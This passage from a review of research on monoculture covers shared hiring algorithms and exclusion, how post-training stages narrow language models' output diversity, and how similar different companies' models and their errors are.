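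Crowding reduces hiring more as the number of firms grows. Baek and colleagues prove that when each firm can interview only a tiny share of the pool, ten firms that all interview the same people make about a tenth as many hires as they would in equilibrium. In the cases they calculated, the best total a central planner could achieve was never more than 15% above the equilibrium total. The equilibrium can involve odd-looking strategies, such as interviewing the top tenth and the third tenth of applicants but skipping the second.

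To follow such a strategy, a firm has to know whom its rivals are interviewing. Baek and colleagues show that a firm can't easily work this out from its own record, because even deciding which of two groups of applicants is the better choice can take hundreds of observations. They conclude that the company running the shared platform would need to tell firms how much competition there is for each applicant. They expect firms without this information to pursue the applicants with the top scores. A shared algorithm then leaves more people without jobs, at least until the firms with vacancies search again.

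In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024), Manish Raghavan, a co-author of the two-firm theorem, finds a similar pressure toward variety among people who create things with AI. In his example, two producers each make one of two kinds of content, worth 3 and 2, and split the value if they make the same kind. A producer with no competitor would always make the first kind. In equilibrium, two competing producers each make the second kind a fifth of the time. Total value would be highest if each did so two-fifths of the time. The average total value is 3 if they never vary, 3.6 in equilibrium and 3.8 at the optimum, so in this example competition recovers most of the value lost when they never vary.

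Raghavan proves that adding competitors makes the equilibrium more varied, though never more varied than is best for society, and that the social optimum has at most twice the equilibrium's value. The proofs assume that users can make a tool's preferences more even but can't change their order. If a tool ranks the river above the thief as a metaphor for time, some prompt or setting will make the two equally likely, but none will make the thief more likely. Users may not be able to even out a heavily tuned model's preferences this far, because if tuning has made an answer extremely rare, there may be no setting that makes it common without also producing nonsense.

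In Raghavan's experiments, six small open-weight models played Scattergories, a word game in which players name something in a category that starts with a given letter and lose out if others give the same answer. Players could raise the temperature, a setting that spreads probability more evenly over possible answers. Playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68%. With more players, Phi-3.5 did better than Llama because its less likely answers were more often valid, while the answers that added variety to Llama's play were mostly wrong. Raghavan suggests that Llama's more extensive post-training could be the reason but did not test the base models.

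Raghavan expects competition to keep homogenization from lasting in markets that reward novelty, but much of what people ask assistants falls outside such markets. In one of Raghavan's examples, teachers who write homework with the same tool have no reason to avoid one another's problems until solutions start to circulate online. Similarly, someone who asks how to treat a headache or answer a landlord loses nothing when a stranger gets the same answer, so competition gives no reason to expect this kind of advice to become more varied.

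### The argument from exclusion

Totals and averages can hide what happens to a person whom every employer turns away. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, and Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, make related arguments about such people. Put together, they run as follows:

1. An arbitrary rejection by one employer need not wrong an applicant, because other employers judge differently.
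2. Employers that use the same algorithm, or algorithms built from the same data, tend to reject the same people.
3. As more employers do this, more people face rejection everywhere, some of them for no good reason.
4. Rejection everywhere does a harm that an isolated rejection does not, because it can leave a person unable to earn a living.

According to the conference version of *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021), human decision-makers each have their own criteria, some bad and some arbitrary, and a single algorithm can replace thousands of these people. An applicant whom one manager rejects for an arbitrary reason can try another firm. Bommasani and colleagues add that even prejudice varies between employers, citing a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions.

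If every firm uses the same system with the same criteria and gives it the same résumé, the results must agree. Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems that share only some components also tend to fail the same people, which they call the component-sharing hypothesis. Their results only partly support it. Systems built from the same training data reliably failed the same people more often. Systems adapted from the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model, did so only in some cases, depending on how the researchers had adapted the model.

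Bommasani and colleagues measure exclusion by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. If five employers each independently reject half of the same applicants, about 3.1% of applicants are rejected by all five. That share rises to 50% if the employers all use the same screen, so the measure is 16.

Being rejected everywhere is not always unjust, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge. A would-be lawyer who has not passed the bar exam has no grounds for complaint when every law firm rejects them. In a later manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel distinguishes unjust cases from others using contractualism, a moral theory under which an arrangement is judged by whether anyone could reasonably reject it. Creel argues that people excluded by a shared system could reasonably reject it if an alternative that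 imposes little burden would reduce exclusion and not just shift it onto others. Creel's preferred alternative is for each firm to select partly at random.

### Full rankings and pass marks

Hedden and Raghavan argue that sharing an algorithm does not cause more people to be rejected by every firm. In their model, the algorithm ranks all the candidates, and firms work down the list until they have filled their jobs. Once the first firm has hired the top candidate, the next firm can hire the runner-up. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. Sharing also does not raise any one person's risk if nothing is known about the rankings. With three candidates and two firms with one job each, a given candidate misses out in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, a third in both cases.

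The same reasoning applies to groups. One shared algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than 90 separate algorithms all are, but a person can miss out without being at the bottom of every list. Someone who is second on every list gets no job if each firm hires one person and each has a different favorite. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that sharing an algorithm is riskier for groups if any algorithm in use is likely to have an extreme bias, and that separate algorithms can be riskier if none is. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when a single ranking determines who gets the jobs.

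The two sides describe different stages of hiring, and both can be right about the same market. Bommasani and colleagues consider a screen with a pass mark, which decides who gets an interview. Suppose 100 people apply to the five employers that each screen out half, and the employers have ten jobs between them. If the employers share a screen, 50 people get five interviews each, whereas with independent screens about 97 people get two or three each on average. Either way, the employers conduct 250 interviews and ten people get jobs.

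The remaining dispute is over the value of an interview that doesn't lead to a job. Creel holds that applicants have a chance only if a human considers them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the start of the season. They concede that an interview can give someone practice and confidence but consider the benefit small. This undervalues interviews in one respect. If the shared screen misjudges a strong applicant, that person never meets an interviewer who could correct the mistake. With separate screens, nearly everyone meets at least one interviewer, so if interviewers can recognize good applicants, the ten jobs are more likely to go to the right people. Hedden and Raghavan accept this gain in information as a real advantage of polyculture, but it also benefits the individuals concerned.

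The assumption that a fixed number of jobs get filled also depends on firms adjusting their cutoffs. In the example based on Peng and Garg's model, the cutoff has to fall from about 1 to 0.5 when firms switch from separate estimates to a shared one. If firms left it at 1, only 12.5% of applicants would clear it, and three-quarters of the jobs would stay empty. Employers would notice the vacancies and lower the cutoff, so the assumption seems reasonable for hiring in the long run.

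Hedden and Raghavan's argument is less convincing outside hiring. They extend it to loans because lenders have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend. But a lender that refuses everyone above a certain level of risk may put the remaining money to another use, so a shared credit score could reduce the number of people who get loans. Advice has no fixed number of places. If every assistant gives people in some unusual situation the same bad advice, nobody else gets good advice in exchange, whereas someone else gets the job when a shared ranking wrongly passes over an applicant. The best reply to the exclusion argument therefore does not apply to most uses of chatbots.

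Other versions of the argument concern chances and the passage of time. A shared ranking might give each candidate a chance of either 0% or 100%, while separate rankings leave most candidates somewhere in between. The philosopher John Broome held that fairness can require giving people with unequal claims unequal chances, so that even those with weaker claims have some chance. Hedden and Raghavan doubt this, and they point out that even if Broome is right, a shared ranking could come closer to the fair chances than separate ones. If two people's fair chances were 90% and 10%, then 100% and 0% would be closer to them than 50% each.

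Sharing an algorithm might also exclude the same people year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work, and that separate algorithms can exclude the same people just as persistently. Suppose two firms each hire their top choice from three candidates. If one ranks them A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, B misses out, and does so again if both rankings reverse the next year. The example proves only that this is possible. Researchers would need to measure how long people stay excluded, using simulated markets and employers' records.

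Hedden and Raghavan also consider two objections about agency that they have heard in conversation but not seen in print. The first is that if firms share one stored score, a rejected applicant can't improve before the next application. They reply that a good algorithm would reward new skills, and that the extra tries people get from separate algorithms mostly help those with time and money. The second is that a single algorithm gives everyone one target to game. They reply that a shared score averaged from many different evaluations is harder to game than any one of them. Both replies assume a well-designed algorithm, and both objections could apply to a crude one.

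### Lost information and lost exploration

Hedden and Raghavan take the objections about knowledge most seriously. Firms that judge applicants separately have more information together than any one of them has alone, and most of it is lost if they share an algorithm that is only as good as a typical firm. But a shared algorithm could be an ensemble, which combines many separate evaluations into one. In Peng and Garg's model, an ensemble that gave each applicant their highest score from any firm would exactly reproduce the advantage of polyculture.

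An ensemble can do better than a polyculture because it uses all the estimates for every decision, while each firm in a polyculture uses only its own. Hedden and Raghavan simulated markets with 1,000 candidates whose true values had a standard deviation of 1. The firms' errors had a standard deviation of 0.5. Firms that shared the average of all the separate estimates made the best hires, followed closely by firms with separate estimates. Firms that shared a single unaveraged estimate did worst.

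The other loss is of exploration, which means trying options whose quality is uncertain. Suppose people arrive one after another and choose between two options, each picking the one with the better record so far. If the better option has a run of bad luck early on, people may stop choosing it, and then they get no new evidence to correct the record. Hedden and Raghavan compare a society in which everyone sees one shared record with a society divided into groups that keep separate records. They prove that, over a long enough time, the society with one record is more likely to end up wrong about which option is better. For example, if each group has a 20% chance of settling permanently on the worse option, the chance that three independent groups all do so is only 0.8%.

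This measure of success favors polyculture because it is based on whether an observer who could see every group's record would identify the better option. A group that has settled on the worse option gains nothing until someone pools the records and tells its members.

Hiring limits the problem, because firms can't all hire the same person and so have to try people further down the list. Even so, in Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of repeated hiring, which had 100 candidates and 200 rounds, firms that judged candidates separately made better hires over time and produced more knowledge about who the best candidates were. When the researchers gave all the firms the pooled starting information of the separate ones, the hires were much better still, and the firms produced about as much knowledge as those judging separately.

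Hedden and Raghavan think outcomes in practice are less bleak than the theorem suggests, because large platforms deliberately show users some less promising results and because people's tastes vary. But they acknowledge that the theorem gives a strong reason to prefer polyculture wherever any number of people can choose the same option. This is often true of advice. Millions of people can try the same remedy or study method on an assistant's recommendation, and nothing forces any of them to try the second-best one.

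The main doubt about ensembles is whether anyone would build them. Hedden and Raghavan admit that combining the judgments of every hiring manager could defeat the purpose of having an algorithm, because every manager would have to assess every candidate. Combining several companies' language models is easier, but if their errors are strongly correlated, they are equivalent to only a few independent models, and the ensemble gains little.

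## Tests of the same model before and after tuning

The formulas for preference tuning predict that a model's answers will narrow, but they assume ideal training on a known reward. To see what happens in practice, researchers give a model the same prompt many times, train it further and repeat the test. If the developer has saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training, researchers can also see which stage narrowed the answers.

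### Measuring the range of answers

Most of these studies measure how much answers differ in meaning with an embedding model, a network that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine distance between two lists is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated. The semantic diversity of a set of answers is the average distance over all pairs.

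Suppose a model writes 16 metaphors about time, eight comparing it to a river and eight to a thief, and the embedding model treats metaphors with the same image as identical and those with different images as unrelated. Of the 120 possible pairs, 64 combine a river with a thief, so semantic diversity is 0.53. With 15 river metaphors and one thief metaphor, it is 0.125.

The Vendi Score turns the same similarities into an effective number of distinct answers. When the answers fall into unrelated groups, as here, it is

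e^(−sum of share × ln(share))

where each share is the fraction of answers in one group. Two equal groups give a score of 2, and the 15-to-1 split gives 1.26.

Measures of wording count distinct words and phrases, and they can rise while semantic diversity falls. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled stories from Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In one version of the model, post-training made the wording more varied (the score rose from 0.23 to 0.80) but the stories more similar in meaning (semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20). Neither measure identifies which ideas are missing, so a model could keep a high score while losing a particular point of view.

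### Early comparisons

In 2024, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's summaries less varied, both across repeated answers to one prompt and across different prompts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that they found no meaningful difference in variety on general instructions.

In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) compared models' writing with the human writing the models had probably learned from. They use "generative monoculture" to mean that some feature, such as sentiment, varies less in a model's text than in the human text. They took ten human reviews of each of 742 books from Goodreads, had models write up to ten reviews of each book, and used a classifier to mark every review as positive or negative. All the human reviews were positive for 2.8% of the books. The figure was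 5.9% for the base model Llama 2, 44.7% for Vicuna, which other developers made from Llama 2 by SFT, and 82.1% for Meta's own Llama 2 chat model, trained with RLHF.

Wu and colleagues conclude that RLHF harms diversity most. The comparison with the base model is convincing, but the comparison between the two tuned models, Vicuna and Meta's model, is weaker evidence. Each was tuned separately from Llama 2 on different data, and Meta's model went through SFT as well as RLHF. Vicuna was also trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which had itself been through RLHF.

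Wu and colleagues also found that, on 100 easy programming problems, correct solutions from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet used a smaller range of algorithms than correct human solutions did. But the models' programs were correct more than twice as often as the human submissions.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Earlier researchers had blamed different stages, some SFT and others DPO or the reward step of RLHF. Karouzos and colleagues suspected that the training data mattered as well as the method. They tested 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks and sampled 16 answers to every prompt.

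The checkpoints are the base model and three lines of training that lead from it. Models in the Think line write out their reasoning before answering. Their SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million examples from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Models in the Instruct line answer directly and learned from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO, and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

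| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The two lines therefore had their largest losses at different stages of the same sequence of methods, although both ended up with similarly little variety. DPO removed only a small amount from the Think line, partly because little was left to remove.

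The averages also hide a large difference between tasks. In the Instruct line, DPO mattered most where an answer is tied to a source text or a fact, and SFT mattered most on open-ended requests:

| Task in the Instruct line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about values and contested topics | −65 | −11 | −1 |
| Difficult requests from real users | −61 | −2 | −1 |
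| Stories | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| General instructions | −47 | −15 | −2 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −20 | −53 | −1 |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | −8 | −48 | −12 |

The first four tasks most resemble requests for advice. On average, SFT removed 56% of the base model's diversity on them and DPO removed about 10%.

The Instruct figures for SFT reflect two rounds of training, because the developers started the Instruct line from the Think model after its SFT. That model had 38% of the base model's diversity, and SFT on the broader Instruct examples raised this to 62%. DPO then removed nearly as much diversity as the second round had restored. This is good evidence that SFT does not always narrow a model, though Karouzos and colleagues caution that retraining an already narrow model may have its own effects.

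Some of the variety that DPO removed had little value. A judge model preferred the Think model's news summaries to human-written references 97% of the time after the first round of SFT. The second round raised diversity but cut that figure to 20%, and DPO brought it back to 95%. But on algebra problems, DPO cut diversity by almost half while accuracy fell from 56% to 51%, so better answers can't explain the drop in diversity there.

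The RL-Zero result of 93% is less encouraging than it looks, because most of these models had changed little. They solved 50% to 61% of grade-school math problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. When a judge compared their stories with the base model's, it picked theirs only about half the time. These results show that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can leave most of a model's variety intact, but not that it can do so while producing a good assistant.

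Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer immediately, to test whether writing out reasoning causes the narrowness. They report that this never restored diversity, but in their scores for the three summarization tasks, diversity roughly doubled in the finished model while quality fell sharply. Diversity changed little on the other tasks, which supports their view that training had narrowed the model itself.

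The tuning stage that narrows outputs most can also change with model size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the breadth of the output distribution in Olmo 2, an earlier generation. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced breadth by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. A ranking of methods based on one model is therefore unlikely to hold for every assistant.

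### Losing wrong answers and losing right ones

A base model's varied answers include many mistakes, so an assistant that stops making them will look less diverse. To separate this improvement from a real loss of alternatives, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks whose answers a program can check. They calculated semantic diversity for all the answers and for the correct ones only.

On the grade-school math problems, for example, diversity among all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.078 in the finished Instruct model, a drop of 0.094. Among correct answers it fell from 0.135 to 0.074, a drop of 0.061. About 65% of the loss therefore remains when wrong answers are left out. Applying the same calculation to their scores on other tasks gives:

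| Task | Base: all answers | Base: correct only | Instruct: all answers | Instruct: correct only | Share of loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

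Karouzos and colleagues report a share of 38% for the short programs, which does not match their published scores. Their other figures are closer to the ones here, and the overall pattern is the same. Nearly all the loss on HumanEval comes from eliminating bad code, and nearly all the loss on IFEval comes from a narrowing among acceptable answers.

The method may understate narrowing on tasks that the base model usually fails. It needs at least two correct answers out of 16 to calculate a distance, so the base model's score comes only from problems it can solve. These are probably easier problems, which may have fewer distinct solutions.

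Tuning made the model much more reliable. On the math problems, the base model's first answer was right 56% of the time, but at least one of its 16 answers was right 95% of the time. Training mostly taught the model to consistently give answers it could already find. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the Think model's by only 0.4, so asking a tuned assistant the same question again to check its first answer gives little new information.

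No program can sort good life advice or good stories from bad, so this method can't divide the loss of variety on open-ended requests. The judge model preferred stories from the finished models in both lines to the base model's 97% of the time, but the judge was itself a tuned assistant and may share their biases. Even if the stories are better for each reader, readers as a group get stories that are more alike.

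### Imitation and what the base model already favored

If SFT causes most of the loss on open-ended requests, the most obvious explanation is the small number of teachers. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep drop in the Think line to its two teachers and recommend using several different models as sources. Their comparison fits this explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of the teachers, because the two sets of examples also differ in subject and format.

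*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* provides better evidence that the examples matter. It trained four small instruction-tuned models on human answers to three social surveys. It divides how often two answers from a model match by how often two people in the same demographic group give the same answer. If a group splits 60 to 40, two of its members agree 52% of the time. A model that always gives the majority answer has a match rate of 100%, so the ratio is 1.92.

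Before the extra training, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After more than about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on too few examples could move a model further from the human level. One model that started near it rose to a ratio of 2.22 on an American survey before recovering. On programming tasks, two of the models initially wrote more varied programs than people did, and SFT made their programs less varied. SFT can therefore teach a model to give a wide range of answers if the examples contain one. These tests used surveys with listed options and short programs, so they don't show how many examples open-ended advice would need.

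In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that the narrowness begins even earlier, in the base model. They gave 100 open-ended prompts to versions of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, another open family, with up to 70 billion parameters. Answers to the same prompt were already very similar after SFT. DPO and reinforcement learning made them only modestly more similar.

To find out what SFT contributes, they trained a Llama 3.1 base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five topics they planned to test or used the images they expected to see. The model still had a favorite image for four of the topics. The team then trained separate copies that each saw one additional metaphor per topic:

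- When the added metaphor used the model's favorite image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of its answers, depending on the topic.
- When it used the sixth most common image, the share was 1% to 12%.
- When it used an implausible image drawn from food, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not pick it up. It still compared time to a river 48% of the time.

The sandwich metaphor took hold once it appeared five to seven times in the training data, so Fortier and colleagues go too far when they conclude that SFT can strengthen a preference but not introduce one. Commercial training sets can repeat an assistant's favorite phrases far more than seven times. The 30 metaphors came from Claude, so they may have passed on some of a tuned assistant's style. Even so, the river metaphor is hard to blame on preference tuning alone, because it appeared in a model that had received none.

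They also report that prompts alone can make a base model converge on favorite answers much as a tuned assistant does. This may explain why a base model can look both varied and narrow. With an ordinary prompt, it may imitate many different writers, but a prompt that casts it as an assistant limits it to one kind of writer. If so, some of the diversity that Olmo 3 lost at SFT came from imitating different writers.

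### Training toward one side of a disagreement

A narrow default would matter less if users could get other views by asking for them. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training also weakens steerability, a model's ability to take a particular perspective when instructed to. They gave each model a one-sided training signal so that they could trace any loss to it.

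The team used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing values. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which depends on how comfortable a person is with uncertainty. The questions cover six such value differences. For each difference, the team trained one copy of a model toward one side and another copy toward the other. They trained GPT-4.1 mini with SFT and DPO, Llama 3.1 with SFT and RLHF, and Gemma 4 with SFT. They kept about half the questions for testing, including every question about work or family.

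With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all test questions, even on topics missing from the training data. As training continued, they also became worse at giving the other side's answer when instructed to. DPO and RLHF also produced both effects, and steerability fell further when the KL penalty was weaker.

Dierking and colleagues then checked whether the models could still tell which answer matched a given view. This ability declined along with steerability, and on most questions where a model failed to follow the instruction, it also failed to identify the right answer. Only a small share of the failures came from a model refusing to give an answer it had identified correctly. When Llama models that had almost completely lost both abilities were trained further on identification alone, both abilities rose above 90% and the trained default stayed mostly in place. The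 identification and instruction prompts were worded similarly, so part of the recovery may be simple transfer from one task to the other.

The multiple-choice results may overstate the loss. The team scored a model by comparing the probabilities of two answer letters, and in some runs training made both letters unlikely. When the models answered in their own words, some could still argue for the opposing side after they stopped choosing its option. That ability also declined, but only with more training.

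The experiment shows what training consistently in one direction can do to a model. Dierking and colleagues say it does not describe deployed assistants, since commercial training mixes many goals and raters often disagree. There is some evidence that finished assistants lose steerability too. The team cites work by Sorensen and colleagues in which released instruction-tuned models were harder to steer than their base models. However, those comparisons cover all of post-training, not just preference tuning. In the controlled experiment, steerability fell under SFT as well as under DPO and RLHF, so a consistent slant in the training data was enough to cause the loss, whether or not the data took the form of preferences.

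### How much to blame on preference tuning

Taken at face value, the Olmo 3 results suggest that preference tuning plays a minor role. DPO accounts for about 6% of the net loss in the Think line and 35% in the Instruct line. On the Instruct line's four open-ended tasks, it accounts for about 14%. Some of the narrowing included in the 35% is useful, as on the news summaries.

These shares probably understate the influence of preferences. The SFT examples came largely from assistants that were already preference-tuned, so some effects of preference tuning appear under SFT. Many of the DPO pairs contrast a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, so that stage partly teaches imitation and is not a pure test of human taste.

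By contrast, the findings of Fortier and colleagues suggest that some favorite answers predate all of this training. For open-ended requests, the base model most plausibly supplies the favorites, and imitation of a few assistants causes most of the narrowing. Preference tuning probably adds a smaller amount directly and an unknown amount through the assistants being imitated. Training one copy of a base model on human-written answers and another on assistant-written answers to the same requests would help measure that unknown amount.

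## Comparisons of models from different companies

Researchers put the same requests to many companies' models to learn whether a person who turns to another company's assistant will get different answers. Testing one model before and after tuning shows only how much the tuning narrows that model's answers. In comparisons across companies, researchers look for a loss of variety in responses to open-ended requests and for shared mistakes on exam questions.

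### Similar answers to open-ended requests

To test models on real requests, Jiang and colleagues took 37,426 short English requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o classified about 26,000 of them as open-ended, meaning that many different answers could be good. Of these, 58% were for creative writing and 15% for brainstorming. The team chose 100 of the requests and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which the paper covers in detail.

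They compared answers using cosine similarity, which is 1 minus the cosine distance used in the Olmo 3 tests, so a higher score means more similar answers. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.82 with qwen-max, a model from another Chinese company.

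These scores are far above those for answers to unrelated requests, which were between 0.1 and 0.2, partly because any two metaphors about time share a subject and a format, even if one is about a river and the other about a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, using 43 of the original models. The median similarity was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the team identified the ideas, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to add variety. That higher share indicates some excess similarity, but an average of 0.71 between two models is about what answers with different ideas would produce.

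The reanalysis also changes the best-known example, metaphors for time. Across the 43 models, 90% of the metaphors used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving, so one image dominated and many others were rare, rather than the metaphors forming two main groups.

Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 25 models' answers to each request, picked the 50 most similar and counted how many models wrote them. The average was about 8. It would be 1 if each model's answers formed a separate group, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the answers were indistinguishable by model. The models' answers therefore overlap but remain partly distinguishable.

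Neither study compares the models with people. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, did so with 390 requests in 13 languages that volunteers had already answered, usually three or more per request. They sampled 50 answers to each from 23 open-weight models and calculated these averages:

| Two answers to the same request | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From one model | 0.857 |
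| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

By this measure, switching to another model closes about half the gap between asking one model twice and asking two people. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave answers that were more alike than two people's answers. The other eight all involved very small models whose writing broke down outside English. In Basque, people's answers were more alike than different models' answers.

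Length may explain some of the difference between models and people, because the models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the volunteers' answers averaged 585. Cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap between one model and people, but Davey and colleagues don't report this check for pairs of different models. The volunteers were also writing for a dataset meant to train assistants, which may have made their answers more uniform than ordinary conversation.

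### The range of claims compared with a web search

Embedding scores reflect style as well as content, so two answers can look alike because both are polite lists. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) counted factual claims instead. The team tested 27 models on 155 topics, including democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, with 200 differently worded requests for each topic. A language model broke the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and another program grouped claims that meant the same thing. The diversity score is the effective number of distinct claims, calculated with the Vendi Score formula by treating the groups as unrelated. For comparison, the team also extracted claims from up to 40 of Google's top results on each topic.

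Every model gave a narrower range of claims than the search results. GPT-5 came closest, with an average of 2,621 effective claims per topic against 3,110 for search, which makes search 18.7% more diverse. University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a press release about the study, states that GPT-5 gives 18.7% less varied information, but the correct figure is 15.7%. The measured gap is a minimum because the researchers could not sample the search results as completely as the models' answers. The gap was also much wider for most models. Without web retrieval, they averaged about 940 effective claims, compared with about 1,600 when they could use retrieved web pages.

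Larger models were less diverse. Compared with medium-sized models, small ones scored about 219 higher and large ones about 186 lower. Newer releases were generally more diverse than older ones in every family except Qwen, and Gemma 3 and GPT-5 showed the largest increases over their predecessors. This counts against the idea that models are steadily becoming more uniform.

Each score measures how varied one system's claims are, not how much different models' claims overlap. Two models could both become more varied while still drawing on the same set of claims. The scores also count false claims along with true ones. They combine 200 requests per topic, so they describe what a large group of users would see. Someone who asks once gets one answer, and someone who searches may read only one page.

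### Shared wrong answers

Exam questions have known answers, so researchers can measure how often two models make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues studied 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, so two models choosing wrong answers at random would pick the same one 12.7% of the time. When both models were wrong, they picked the same answer 42.3% of the time, and every pair exceeded the chance rate. On HELM, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% by chance, and 97.5% of pairs exceeded the chance rate.

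Models with a common origin made more of the same mistakes. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to the rate at which two models gave the same wrong answer, and having the same base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, coming from the same company added 2.2 points.

Accuracy mattered more on HELM than on Hugging Face. For HELM, Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models from different companies give the same wrong answer 52% of the time if both are one standard deviation below average in accuracy, and 74% if both are one above. The same calculation for Hugging Face gives 39% and 45%. A panel made up of each company's best model may therefore produce unusually similar mistakes.

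Models sold under different brands may not be different models, either. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion about accuracy with a measure they call CAPA:

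CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each answer is drawn from the model's own probabilities. For models with accuracies p and q on questions with k options, chance agreement is

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) / (k − 1)

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. On their similarity scale, 0 means two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and 1 means complete agreement. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks.

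Shared mistakes limit the accuracy of a majority vote among models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Including weak models can also lower a vote's accuracy, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because 15 models with independent errors, each right only 70% of the time, would produce a correct majority on 95% of questions.

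### Agreement that comes from the questions

Most of these comparisons depend on a baseline, which is the agreement expected from independent models. CAPA's baseline uses only the models' accuracies, so differences in difficulty between questions raise the CAPA score, just as they raise the correlation between errors.

Suppose two models are each right on 70% of a set of questions with four options. Chance agreement under the CAPA formula is 0.49 + 0.09 / 3, or 52%. Now suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model has a 90% chance of being right on an easy question and a 50% chance on a hard one. On any given question, the models answer independently and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. They agree on 81% of the easy questions and 33% of the hard ones, an average of 57%. CAPA is then 0.11 instead of 0.

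Tempting wrong answers add to the effect. Suppose a model that gets a question wrong picks the most tempting wrong option 75% of the time and each of the other two 12.5% of the time. Two independent models then choose the same wrong answer on 59% of the questions they both miss, almost exactly the average that Kim and colleagues found on HELM. CAPA rises to 0.18.

Jo and colleagues allowed for both effects by estimating a separate difficulty for every answer option. With this baseline, some strongly positive correlations on HELM became slightly negative. But if every model tends to choose the same wrong answer, that may be a shared flaw, and treating it as a property of the question can hide the correlated errors researchers are looking for.

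How correlated models' errors appear also depends on which models are used to estimate difficulty. When Jo and colleagues used only OpenAI's models, those models' errors appeared almost unrelated. The correlations reappeared as the team added other companies' models. The team also tested 40 random forests, a simpler kind of prediction program, trained to predict people's incomes. The forests were similar by design, but their errors looked independent until the team added other kinds of programs.

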